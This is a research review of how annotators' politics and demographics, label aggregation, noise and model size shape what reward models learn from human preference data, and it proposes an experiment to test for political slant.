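Later projects collected judgments of chatbots instead of social media posts and recorded who made each judgment. DICES, published in 2023, contains safety ratings of conversations between people and a chatbot. In one part, 123 people rated each of 350 conversations. The standard error of the share who call a conversation unsafe is therefore at most 4.5 percentage points, so researchers can tell a conversation that divides people from one that happened to get a few unusual raters.

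DICES raters disagreed a great deal, and their demographics explain little of it. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports a Krippendorff's α of 0.24 for the DICES conversations, where 1 means raters always agree and 0 means they agree no more often than by chance. When the researchers predicted ratings from demographics, race had the largest coefficient, at 0.56. In the four other datasets they examined, the largest coefficients ranged from 1.35 to 2.53, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. The researchers suggest that judgments of harm are too complex for demographics to predict well.

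PRISM (2024) covers about 1,500 people in 75 countries and links each person's survey answers to their conversations with a range of language models. Participants chose their own topics, which makes the conversations realistic but complicates comparisons between groups. If conservatives rate chatbot answers lower than liberals do, they may have different standards or have asked about different things.

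The ideology in a preference dataset depends on the variety of the responses as well as on the annotators, who can only choose between the responses on offer. If both answers about rent control are the same cautious overview, a socialist and a libertarian have nothing political to disagree about, and their choices will reflect tone or formatting. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the Community Alignment project compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the outputs of 21 leading language models, and found that the models' responses varied much less than the people's preferences did. The project's remedy is to sample more varied responses, which should help a reward model learn what different people value but would also give it more ideology to pick up.

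### How 1,095 people rated the same kind of answers

Ali and colleagues ran the most direct study of annotator politics and AI responses so far. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses on toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings. The prompts, all about gender, came from safety and bias benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter model without safety training wrote the responses, and was sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or to focus on equality. All participants rated responses from the same pool of 1,761, so unlike in PRISM, their ratings couldn't be affected by differences in what each group had asked the model.

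The table gives the odds ratio for each group comparison, with the statistically significant ones in bold. An odds ratio above 1 means the first group tended to give higher ratings than the second, after adjustment for age, country and the other characteristics.

| Rating | Conservative vs. liberal | Men vs. women | Black vs. White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.94 | **0.82** | 1.02 |
| Stereotypical bias | 1.04 | **0.79** | 1.00 |
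| Helpfulness | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Sensitivity | **1.28** | 1.07 | **1.58** |
| Emotional awareness | **1.27** | 1.01 | **1.44** |

Ali and colleagues express these results as percentage differences in odds. When they report that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did, they mean that a man's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower. If half of women agree that a response is toxic, about 45% of comparable men will. Likewise, if half of liberals call a response emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives will, and if half of White participants do, about 59% of Black participants will.

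Politics made no visible difference to judgments of helpfulness, the dimension closest to what ordinary preference labels record, but a survey of this size could miss a lean of 54% to 46%, which a reward model could learn from enough labels. Judging by the published p-values, the standard error of each political comparison is around 0.1 on the log-odds scale, so the true difference between conservatives and liberals could be about five percentage points in either direction.

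The two significant political differences are not very secure. The five regressions contain 70 coefficients in total, and chance alone would produce three or four with p-values below 0.05. The political differences have p-values of 0.006 and 0.010. Only 208 participants were conservative or fairly conservative, compared with 587 on the liberal side.

The regressions estimate one average shift per group across all responses, so they show that conservatives rated emotional awareness more generously overall. Preference labels would not record that general difference in strictness. Finding a slant that a reward model could learn would require testing whether conservatives rated the "Republican voter" responses higher *relative to* the "equality" responses than liberals did. Ali and colleagues could have run this test, since they wrote the responses from opposing viewpoints, but their regressions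 don't include it.

Disagreement within the groups was large. On toxicity, Krippendorff's α was 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.38 among both men and women, 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants. Knowing that two people are both conservative therefore does little to predict whether they will agree on a particular response. Across the whole pool, raters gave differing scores in about 85% of cases. Many people also gave the same response ratings that might seem incompatible, and about a fifth of the responses rated emotionally aware were also rated toxic.

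### Training models on one group's ratings

To test whether these modest differences carry over to models trained on the ratings, Ali and colleagues divided the ratings by group, kept an equal number from each group being compared, and trained a separate copy of a language model on each group's ratings. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In place of a reward model's score, DPO uses

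$$s_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the original. The score is how much more likely the response has become since training began. The loss is otherwise the same as for a reward model, with the gap between two of these scores inside the sigmoid. The results are therefore relevant to reward models, but they measure what the trained model writes and not how a reward model would score other people's text.

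Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the outputs for emotional awareness and toxicity, both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In results pooled over the seven models, training on liberal ratings instead of conservative ones raised emotional awareness by 0.049, or about five more emotionally aware responses in every hundred. Training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. All three differences were statistically significant.

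Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings improved emotional awareness by 0.083 over the untrained models, and the political difference is more than half as large as that improvement. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings.

Conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. The same happened with Black participants. Perhaps models learn less from generous ratings, because a rater who calls almost everything emotionally aware gives the model few examples of what to avoid. Or the difference may come from the judge, GPT-4o-mini. If it judges emotional awareness more as liberal and White participants do, it will give higher scores to models trained on those participants' ratings. Ali and colleagues compared the judge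 with two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, which is reassuring in general, but the check is far too coarse to rule out a bias of five points.

The researchers found no significant spillover between the two dimensions. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness (p = 0.86). Models trained on emotional awareness ratings did not differ significantly in toxicity, whether the comparison was between liberal and conservative raters (p = 0.50) or White and Black raters (p = 0.88). This suggests that models trained on a group's ratings of one dimension didn't pick up the rest of the group's outlook. But the researchers tested only two dimensions, neither of them political. They didn't check, for example, whether a model trained on conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness would argue differently about taxes.

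The study covers seven models but is of limited help on the question of size, because it reports group differences only as averages over all seven and leaves the breakdown to its code repository. The supplement's tables for each model give scores on a general-knowledge test instead. Ali and colleagues describe the group effects as consistent across models, which hints that the effects did not rise steeply with size, but the paper doesn't report a test of this.

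Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret, because the models come from several families and had different prior training. On the general-knowledge test, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 40.5% before training, while the 7-billion-parameter one scored 31.5%. The three 3-billion-parameter models ranged from 23.6% to 52.9%. Parameter count is a poor guide to capacity in this collection, so a proper test would need one family of models at several sizes.

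### Keeping every rating or taking a vote

Most of the 1,761 responses had around three raters, who usually disagreed, so Ali and colleagues also compared ways of combining their ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, and averaging each response's ratings reduced it by 0.229. The reductions were smaller for majority voting (0.158), picking one rater at random (0.146), and using only responses on which all raters agreed (0.039).

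They conclude that disagreement contains useful information, which a majority vote suppresses along with minority perspectives. That may be true, but the details suggest a more mundane explanation for much of the gap. When three raters use a five-point scale, all three will often give different ratings. There is then no majority, and the procedure breaks the tie at random, which would explain why majority voting did hardly better than picking one rater. Averaging also leaves a single rating per response, but it did almost as well as keeping every rating. So the number of training examples can't be the main reason for the gap, except perhaps for the few unanimous responses.

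How the ratings were processed affected toxicity more than the annotators' gender did. Toxicity differed by 0.084 between keeping all ratings and taking a majority vote, compared with 0.035 between using women's and men's ratings. Reducing the five-point scale to a binary one made toxicity worse by 0.044. Developers concerned about whose values a model learns should probably check how the ratings were combined as well as who gave them.

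Majority voting can also make a slant larger. Suppose each annotator independently picks the left-leaning of two answers 54% of the time. If three annotators vote on each pair, the left-leaning answer wins with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)=0.56$$

and with 25 annotators it wins about 66% of the time. A reward model trained on individual choices would learn a score gap of 0.16 between the two answers. Trained on the three-person vote it would learn 0.24, and on the 25-person vote about 0.65. Nobody's views have changed, but a faint lean has become a fairly strong one, which a small model would have less trouble learning.

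### Can demographics predict an individual's label?

If group membership shapes judgments, telling a model who the annotator is should help it predict that annotator's choices. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 US annotators of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations (the last from DICES). They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with the kind of output layer that reward models use. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

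Demographics somewhat improved predictions for new texts rated by annotators the model had seen in training. Annotator ID numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID numbers barely improved them further. For annotators the model had never seen, demographics gave a negligible improvement over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues then worked out why demographics had seemed to help. The benefit was largest for annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, and there was no consistent gain for annotators who shared a common profile. The model had used a profile such as "a 40-to-44-year-old Hispanic woman with a college degree" to identify one particular person and learn how that person tends to label text. It had learned very little about how women, Hispanic people or people in their forties judge text in general. A reward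 model normally gets neither demographics nor annotator ID numbers, so it resembles the text-only version.

The four characteristics did not include political leaning, which is a serious gap for this report's question. Sap and colleagues found that attitudes predicted ratings better than race or gender did, and Orlikowski and colleagues cite a smaller study of sexism ratings with a similar result. They also cite an experiment in which demographics worked better than ID numbers, so their own finding may depend on the dataset. Their paper does not prove that annotators' politics don't matter.

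Xu and colleagues made better use of demographics by building them into the structure of the model. Their system contains several small subnetworks, called experts, and chooses which experts make each prediction based on the text and the annotator's identity and demographics. It did best on data where annotators disagreed a lot. On the largest dataset, in which 17,172 people rated the toxicity of 107,620 comments, it outperformed every system it was compared with for every demographic group.

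Their test doesn't separate the effects of groups from those of individuals as cleanly, because the system also learns about each annotator, and in four of the five datasets at least 85% of the annotators overlapped between training and test. The large toxicity dataset provides more persuasive evidence because the overlap was only 40%. On the DICES conversations, where demographics predict little, the expert system performed worse than an ordinary language model given the same information in text form.

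Xu and colleagues attribute their system's advantage to its structure rather than its size. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter language model they compared it with had more trainable parameters (3.4 million against 2.5 million), yet it was often worse at predicting how different groups would judge a text. Because the comparison is between two designs, it can't show what would happen if one were scaled up. Still, it counts against the idea that a larger model will find group differences in the data just because it has the capacity to represent them.

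Political material may be different. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, collected about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images from 5,575 US adults and trained a classifier to predict which groups would view an image more favorably. Groups disagreed regularly enough that the classifier could predict this for new images from their visual content. Some images split people by party, others by a different identity or by a combination, such as Democratic women against Republican men.

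In one of Sirotkina's results, an apparently neutral score reflects such a division. Earlier researchers had scored protest images for how violent they looked. The classifier predicted that Republicans and conservatives would view the images with higher violence scores more favorably. A model trained to predict perceived violence would therefore separate images along partisan lines, even if nobody had mentioned parties. A reward model trained on "helpfulness" could do something similar with text, though protest images are far more political than the average chatbot request.

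### Annotators who change during the job

The same annotator may judge differently at the end of a long shift of reading about abuse than at the start. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that such changes in a rater's state could produce patterns that look like shared values. In their model, if a fraction *f* of labels comes from annotators in an altered state, and that state changes the probability of preferring a certain response by δ, the pooled preference changes by *f*δ. For example, if a fifth of labels are affected and the probability rises by 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%, and a well-fitted reward model learns a score gap of 0.12.

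One would expect a gap of about that size from a weak political lean, and a single label isn't enough to distinguish ideology from a reaction to distressing work. Over time, an annotator's ideology should stay much the same from Monday morning to Friday afternoon, while a reaction to distressing work should build up with exposure and perhaps fade after a break. The content should also differ, since Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained annotators to favor responses that offer immediate comfort and validation, mainly on prompts about distress or loneliness. If one group happened to get more of the upsetting material, this effect could be confused with a group difference in ratings of emotional awareness, like the one between liberals and conservatives in Ali and colleagues' study.

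Their framework also shows why a large number of annotators may be less reassuring than it sounds. Annotators who work for the same vendor, under the same conditions, may make correlated judgments. For clusters of *n* people whose judgments have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent annotators shrinks by a factor of

$$D=1+(n-1)\rho$$

With clusters of 200 annotators and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, sampling variance rises by a factor of 20.9, so 1,000 annotators give about as much information as 48 independent ones. This applies to politics too, since people hired in one region may share a political outlook. With this much clustering, detecting a 54% lean takes about 13,000 labels instead of 625.

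All of these values are illustrative. Nobody has measured the correlation among preference annotators, and most of the evidence about strain comes from content moderation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a method but no measurements. Their planned pilot would compare three versions of one 8-billion-parameter model on 200 prompts to check whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. It could not show that annotators' states caused any difference it found. A direct test would need each annotator's labels in order and a record of what that person had read before, but companies keep such data private.

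For now, rater state has no evidence of its own, but it is a rival explanation that researchers should rule out when they find a pattern in preference labels. The closest thing to a measurement is the lean that Ghafouri and colleagues found among inconsistent annotators, but their finding doesn't link that lean to stress.

### The political pattern next to individual variation

By a rough estimate from Ali and colleagues' figures, political leaning accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in individual ratings of emotional awareness, one of the two dimensions where it had a significant effect. Their statistical model assumes that behind each rating lies a continuous opinion, with random variation whose variance is π²/3, or about 3.29. On the same scale, conservatives are 0.24 above liberals, and centrists are 0.07 above liberals. Given how many participants belonged to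 each camp, these differences contribute a variance of about 0.008, compared with 3.29 from random variation.

Sap and colleagues' figure for anti-Black posts was 14% to 19%, more than fifty times as much. Part of the difference arises because they averaged each person's ratings over five similar posts, which removes much of the randomness in single judgments and makes a person's stable characteristics look more important. The rest is presumably because they chose posts on which they expected political attitudes to matter. Ordinary preference data consist of single judgments, mostly about requests with no political content, so the figure for such data should be much closer to the lower one.

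Even so, enough labels can reveal a pattern this small. If the difference between liberals and conservatives on emotional awareness (50% against 56%) carried over to choices between responses, it would be detectable with about 560 relevant labels from each group. But real annotator pools are mixed. If one pool were half liberal and half conservative and another were three-quarters liberal, their preferences would differ by only 1.5 percentage points, and detecting that would take around 9,000 relevant labels from each. In most preference datasets, the number of labels on political questions is likely to limit what a reward model can learn about annotator ideology well before the model's capacity does.

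## Experiments that vary the size of the reward model

Extra labels also helped more than a larger model in experiments on ordinary preference data. In 2021, OpenAI researchers gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser, had it write answers with references, and trained reward models to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling its parameters raised it by about 0.4%, though that trend was noisier. At those rates, ten times the data would add about 6 percentage points, and ten times the parameters would add about 1.3.

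A year later, Anthropic researchers trained seven reward models, with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on crowdworkers' choices between chatbot replies. For the helpfulness labels, accuracy roughly followed

$$\text{Accuracy}\approx 0.72+0.015\,\ln\frac{D}{80{,}000}+0.007\,\ln\frac{P}{100\text{ billion}}$$

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of comparisons. The researchers write "log" without stating its base, but elsewhere they give log(64) as about 4.2, so they mean the natural logarithm, ln. Multiplying a quantity by ten therefore adds 2.30 to its logarithm. A model ten times larger gains 0.007 × 2.30 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points of accuracy, while ten times the data gains 0.015 × 2.30 = 0.035, or 3.5 points. The formula isn't a general law. On a dataset of choices between summaries, the learning curves changed abruptly somewhere between a few hundred million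 and a few billion parameters.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a reward model has learned faint patterns, though. If one pair in a hundred has a left-leaning answer and annotators prefer it 54% of the time, learning that preference adds 0.04 percentage points to overall accuracy. A gain of 1.6 points could come from learning forty such patterns or from learning none.

A more informative Anthropic result comes from training on labels that mixed two often conflicting criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness. When the researchers made the harmlessness labels count ten times as much, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% in the smallest model and by only 1.5% in the largest. The largest model seems to have learned when each criterion applies, while the smallest traded helpfulness off against harmlessness. A reward model needs a similar ability to learn, for example, that its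 annotators lean left on housing and right on immigration.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed a preliminary round of training on preference data from public forums, so that a model would later need fewer human labels. Wang and colleagues scaled this round up in their WorldPM project. They paired answers to the same question on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and counted the answer with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred. They trained language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million such pairs, in a single pass, and measured the loss on 12 test sets.

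Adversarial tests pair a sound response with one that reads well but contains a planted error or misses the point. Models of all three sizes improved steadily on these as the training data grew. On the six objective tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, size made a large difference. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them, the 7-billion one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the 72-billion one improved throughout.

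In subjective tests, a model predicts someone's judgment. Wang and colleagues used choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena (a site where people compare chatbots' answers), trained annotators' ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset, and labels from GPT-4. On these tests, the loss soon stopped falling, and in some cases it rose. The 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter one.

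This seems to be evidence against the idea that larger reward models learn subtler human preferences, because such preferences should show up in subjective tests. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the test annotators like different things. A model that learns from the forum to reward concise answers will do badly on a test whose annotators like long ones, even if it has become a better judge of usefulness.

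To check this, they separated style from content. Let *D* be the difference between a model's scores for two responses, and let *Z* be a list of four style differences: length, and the numbers of bulleted or numbered lists, headings and bold phrases. They predicted the test labels from

$$R=\alpha D+\beta^{\top}Z$$

and chose the weights α and β that fitted those labels best. Every model then gets the best possible use of style, so any remaining difference between models should come from something else. For comparison, they repeated the fit with β set to zero.

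Controlling for style hardly affected the results for HelpSteer2, whose annotators had followed detailed guidelines. It had a large effect for Chatbot Arena and GPT-4, and this effect grew with model size and training data. With style controlled, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the two human-labeled tests but was still slightly behind on GPT-4's labels.

So style explains much of the apparent tie between the two sizes, but not why more training data failed to help, which Wang and colleagues leave open. They also acknowledge that they didn't control for emotional preferences or cultural tendencies. A political difference between forum voters and Chatbot Arena visitors would also be uncontrolled.

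Wang and colleagues also trained reward models directly on three public preference datasets, without the forum stage, which allows a simpler comparison of sizes. The table gives these models' accuracy in percent, with style controlled, first at 7 billion parameters and then at 72 billion.

| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
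| Chatbot Arena choices | 63.3 → 64.8 | 63.2 → 65.1 | 66.2 → 68.1 |
| Knowledge questions | 63.6 → 70.2 | 65.6 → 72.4 | 68.0 → 79.0 |
| Harmlessness | 72.7 → 69.4 | 69.7 → 69.6 | 62.9 → 60.5 |

Reward models with ten times the parameters scored 1.4 to 2.0 points higher at matching people's choices, close to the 1.6 points that Anthropic's formula predicts, and about 7 to 11 points higher on knowledge questions. On harmlessness, the most value-laden of the three tests, the larger model did no better or somewhat worse. GPT-4 supplied most of the harmlessness labels, so the drop may partly reflect differences between the model's scores and GPT-4's judgments of harm. Most of the larger model's gain on these tests looks like knowledge, which probably comes from its base model.

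### Pairs that go against the pattern

The WorldPM result closest to the question of ideology is about answer length. On StackExchange, longer answers tend to get more votes, and length is a very easy cue to learn. Wang and colleagues compared how often each model and the voters preferred the longer answer. The models relied on length more than the voters did, but this reliance tended to fall towards the voters' level with more training data and larger models. The same was true of formatting.

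The researchers then split their held-out pairs by whether the longer or shorter answer had won. Where the longer answer had won, accuracy was already 82% very early in training and stayed about there. Where the shorter answer had won, accuracy started at 57% and rose slowly, by about the same small amount with each doubling of the training data. To improve on these pairs, the model had to learn what made some short answers better without getting worse on the pairs where the longer answer was better. Theories about the order of learning would predict roughly this pattern.

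Other crude cues also seem to lose influence as models grow. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) prompted language models to choose the better of two summaries, then swapped the order and asked again. The smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 chose the same position both times for 56% of pairs, compared with 21% for a larger version and 18% for the largest. These models were prompted to act as labelers, not trained as reward models, but position is a useful test because it should have no effect on the choice.

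Style still biases more recent models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied one feature of a response at a time and found that reward models and AI evaluators preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. For vague or jargon-heavy responses, their preferences differed from people's more than half the time.

If annotators prefer left-leaning answers only because those answers tend to cite better sources, a small reward model may reward the political lean itself. A larger model that can recognize good sourcing should rely less on the lean as a proxy, and so be less slanted.

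If the annotators' preferences really are political but differ by issue, as in the earlier example of housing and immigration, a larger model may learn the lean on each issue while a small one learns only the average. The larger model's average slant would be no greater, but it would have learned its annotators' politics in much more detail. A larger model could therefore rely less on crude cues and still learn subtler ideology.

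The pairs that WorldPM learned slowly are a minority of *pairs*, though, not the choices of a minority of people. The same voter can upvote a long answer to one question and a short answer to another. This result doesn't suggest that a larger reward model reflects conservative annotators' preferences better when most of the pool is liberal, since it can still only match the pooled preference.

### What forum votes leave out

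StackExchange voters are a poor stand-in for paid annotators. They choose which questions to read, and answers posted early have more time to collect votes. Most of the questions are about programming or mathematics. A vote total also combines several people's judgments, so, a little like a majority vote among annotators, it can turn a slight lean into a stronger one.

Wang and colleagues also considered Reddit and Quora, but rejected them after training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each forum. The Reddit model predicted 55.1% of Chatbot Arena choices, compared with 62.8% for the StackExchange model. Excluding Reddit and Quora was sensible for a general-purpose reward model, but they probably contain far more political argument than StackExchange, so leaving them out removed much of the ideology that a larger model might have learned.

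They report that training only on mathematics questions works about as well as training on all of StackExchange, and conclude that human preferences hardly depend on the subject. Their benchmarks mostly test whether a response is correct, useful or safe. The conclusion is plausible for those criteria, but extending it to abortion or taxation would be a stretch.

Wang and colleagues also take one of their experiments as a sign that apparently contradictory votes are genuine preferences, but the experiment can't distinguish such preferences from noise. They used an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model to find pairs where it disagreed with the voters, and trained a new model only on those. The new model predicted about 38% of Chatbot Arena choices, almost as far below 50% as the 63% they got from pairs where the reward model and the voters agreed was above it. But even if the contradictory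 votes had been random, selecting the ones that contradict the reward model would have produced labels that consistently reverse its judgments, and a new model would have learned the reverse.

### Do larger models copy a supervisor's errors?

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study by OpenAI, approached a related problem by replacing the human annotator with a small model. The researchers trained a weak supervisor on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger student on those imperfect labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

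$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the large student model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 70% and the student scores 61%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap. A 10% recovery was typical on the preference data used for ChatGPT's reward models, and recovery almost never exceeded 20%, so a large reward model trained on a weaker supervisor's choices was only slightly better than the supervisor. On ordinary language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap.

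Larger students consistently copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to imitate. This is an example of inverse scaling, though the term is a little confusing here because the behavior that shrinks is undesired. But when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the correct preference labels often rose and then fell within a single pass over the data, as it started to fit the supervisor's errors. Training for a single pass doesn't prevent a model from learning errors that recur across many examples.

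The type of error seems to matter more than the number of errors. In one set of tests, the researchers trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal features and gave them three kinds of faulty labels:

- With random errors, the student ended up far more accurate than its labels.
- With errors from a supervisor that the student could imitate perfectly, the student hardly improved on the supervisor.
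- With a mixture of the two, the student got rid of the random errors and ended up close to the imitable supervisor, systematic mistakes included.

Annotator ideology most resembles the mixture because it combines a consistent lean with a lot of individual variation. A capable reward model should average out the variation and keep the lean. Unlike a supervisor's factual mistake, though, a preference between two fair political answers can't be checked against a correct answer.

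Other tests in the study support this reading. When the researchers put all the wrong labels on the longest prompts, students picked up the errors much faster than when the same number were spread at random. In an extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's label into every prompt, which made imitation trivial, and the share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to almost zero.

The main experiments don't show that larger reward models will resist their annotators' politics. The students in those experiments had trouble reproducing the odd mistakes of smaller language models, but a political lean is probably much easier to reproduce, at least for a base model that has read a lot of political text. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns that future models may be far better at imitating humans than its students were at imitating small models.

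Later theoretical work clarifies when a student can improve on its supervisor. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) finds that the improvement grows with how much the student disagrees with the supervisor, so a student that copies perfectly gains nothing. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors trained on data in which a minority group is underrepresented. In their mathematical model, a student with enough labels always improves on its supervisor if the group's share is the same in the supervisor's training data and in the examples it later labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail to improve however many labels it gets. Their experiments mostly use standard tests of spurious correlation in images, such as birds photographed against misleading backgrounds, so it is unknown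 how far the results apply to preference labels.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied reward models, using supervisors with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters and students with 8 billion. They trained each student on one preference dataset and tested it on others with the same broad aim, such as harmlessness. Students often did well on new pairs from the dataset they had trained on but improved much less on the others. One student beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on the original dataset and by 0.52 on another.

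Le and colleagues think that training on weak labels pulls a student towards features specific to one dataset. Penalizing the student for moving its internal representations away from the base model's gave the best or joint-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. An annotator pool's unusual political lean would also be a dataset-specific feature, so the penalty might reduce how much of it the student picks up. The penalty might also preserve the base model's existing values. The study used only one student size in each model family, so it can't show whether larger students pick up more of these features.

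### Wrong labels and model size

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that the share of noisy labels in common public preference datasets ranges from very low to nearly 50%. Such estimates depend on what counts as noise, and a method that treats every disagreement as an error will also count political dissent as noise.

A few experiments deliberately add label errors and use more than one model. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained two reward models on Anthropic's public preference data, swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a growing share of it. Swapping 16.3% of labels halved the average score gap for the smaller model, DeBERTa. For the larger model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, the same drop took 32.6%. The study suggests that greater capacity makes a reward model more robust, but the models also differ in architecture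 and prior training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

"Robustness" may be the wrong word, because Gemma seems to have stayed more confident than its labels justified. Swapping a share ε of the labels multiplies a preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε. With a quarter of the labels swapped, a preference of 70% becomes 60%, and the matching score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.41. Whatever the original preference, a model that fitted its labels exactly would lose at least half its score gap by the time 25% were swapped.

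Accuracy was a poor indicator of swapped labels, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of them were swapped. With half of them swapped, the labels contained no information about which response was better, yet the resulting scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with response length, compared with 0.16 for clean labels. The two figures use different correlation measures, so the increase is approximate.

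Slants caused by noise may not average out over many training runs. A reward model with nothing to learn may rely on whatever feature is most prominent in its base model. If that feature were political, the slant could recur from run to run, even with an evenly divided annotator pool.

Aouad and colleagues used only one model family, which makes the comparison cleaner. In their noisy condition, the simulated annotators chose at random according to Bradley–Terry probabilities, so 33.6% of labels differed from the noiseless ones. Their formula for how performance grows with the number of comparisons still explained 95% of the variation for the 0.6-billion-parameter reward model and 96% for the 1.7-billion one, compared with 99% for both without noise. These percentages measure how well the formula fits, not how much performance each model lost. The researchers didn't repeat the noisy condition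 with their 4-billion-parameter model, and their simulated errors didn't lean consistently in any direction, political or otherwise, beyond the annotating model's own preferences.

Consistent errors are more relevant than random ones because, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue, a reward model averages out random noise but learns a systematic shift. They point to evidence from supervised learning that a larger dataset doesn't reliably prevent this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* tested an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on systematically shifted labels. Its average score on a standard benchmark stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean labels and 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were random. These scores are reassuring about the model's general quality, but a developer who tracked only this benchmark could easily miss a systematic shift.

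### An experiment nobody seems to have run

The most direct test would be to add a political lean of known strength to preference labels and train reward models of several sizes on them. No one appears to have published such an experiment, though one may exist somewhere less visible.

Neither of the closest experiments fully tests this question. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) planted biases towards a certain format or longer answers, at adjustable strengths, and tested models on pairs where the bias was reversed. It did this to compare ordinary reward models with a model that writes out a reasoned judgment, and neither bias was ideological. Gaebler and colleagues planted gender stereotypes at known strengths, as described earlier, to test whether a policy model would inherit them.

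Gaebler and colleagues restricted capacity in another way, with a reward model that scores responses only on a fixed list of criteria. This model has less capacity to learn biases that depend on something missing from the list, but it can still learn biases that are on it. When a language model labeled pairs under written principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy, the fitted weight on sycophancy was still positive. The researchers then added a rule that undesirable behaviors could never receive a positive weight. Limiting what a reward model can represent can therefore limit what it learns from its annotators, but using a smaller network is different because it may keep the crude biases and lose the fine distinctions.

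Researchers could run the missing experiment without unusual resources. They could add 5,000 pairs of political answers, matched for accuracy, length and sourcing, to an ordinary preference dataset, and label them so that the left-leaning answer wins 52%, 54% or 60% of the time. With that many pairs, even the 52% lean would be nearly three standard errors from an even split. They would then train reward models of several sizes from one model family, using several random seeds for each size, and compare the learned score gaps with the predicted ones.

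Each model would also need a twin trained with the political labels reversed. If one twin scored the left-leaning answer 0.30 higher on average and the other scored it 0.02 lower, half the difference between them, 0.16, would be the effect of the labels, which matches the gap a 54% lean should produce. The average of the two, 0.14, would come from the base model or the rest of the data. Repeating this at each size would show whether larger models learn weaker leans or just start from different values. Without such an experiment, the closest available evidence on politics and size comes from audits of finished reward models, where nobody controlled the labels.

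## Political audits of reward models of different sizes

An audit tests a finished reward model without access to its training data. The auditor has the model score pairs of statements that take opposite political positions and otherwise differ as little as possible, then compares the average scores of the two sides. Audits can show whether larger models are more slanted, but they can't by themselves show where a slant came from.

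Comparing the amount of slant across models is harder than finding its direction, because each model has its own scale. A score gap has a fixed meaning under the Bradley–Terry model, but some developers train with other objectives, and extra passes over the labels can widen the gaps. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) measured how much scores changed when a sentence about a worker used "she" instead of "he". The average change was 0.002 in one reward model and 26.975 in another. They attribute the difference mainly to scale and warn against reading it as a difference in bias.

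One way around the problem is to divide the gap by the spread of the scores:

$$d=\frac{\bar r_{\text{left}}-\bar r_{\text{right}}}{s}$$

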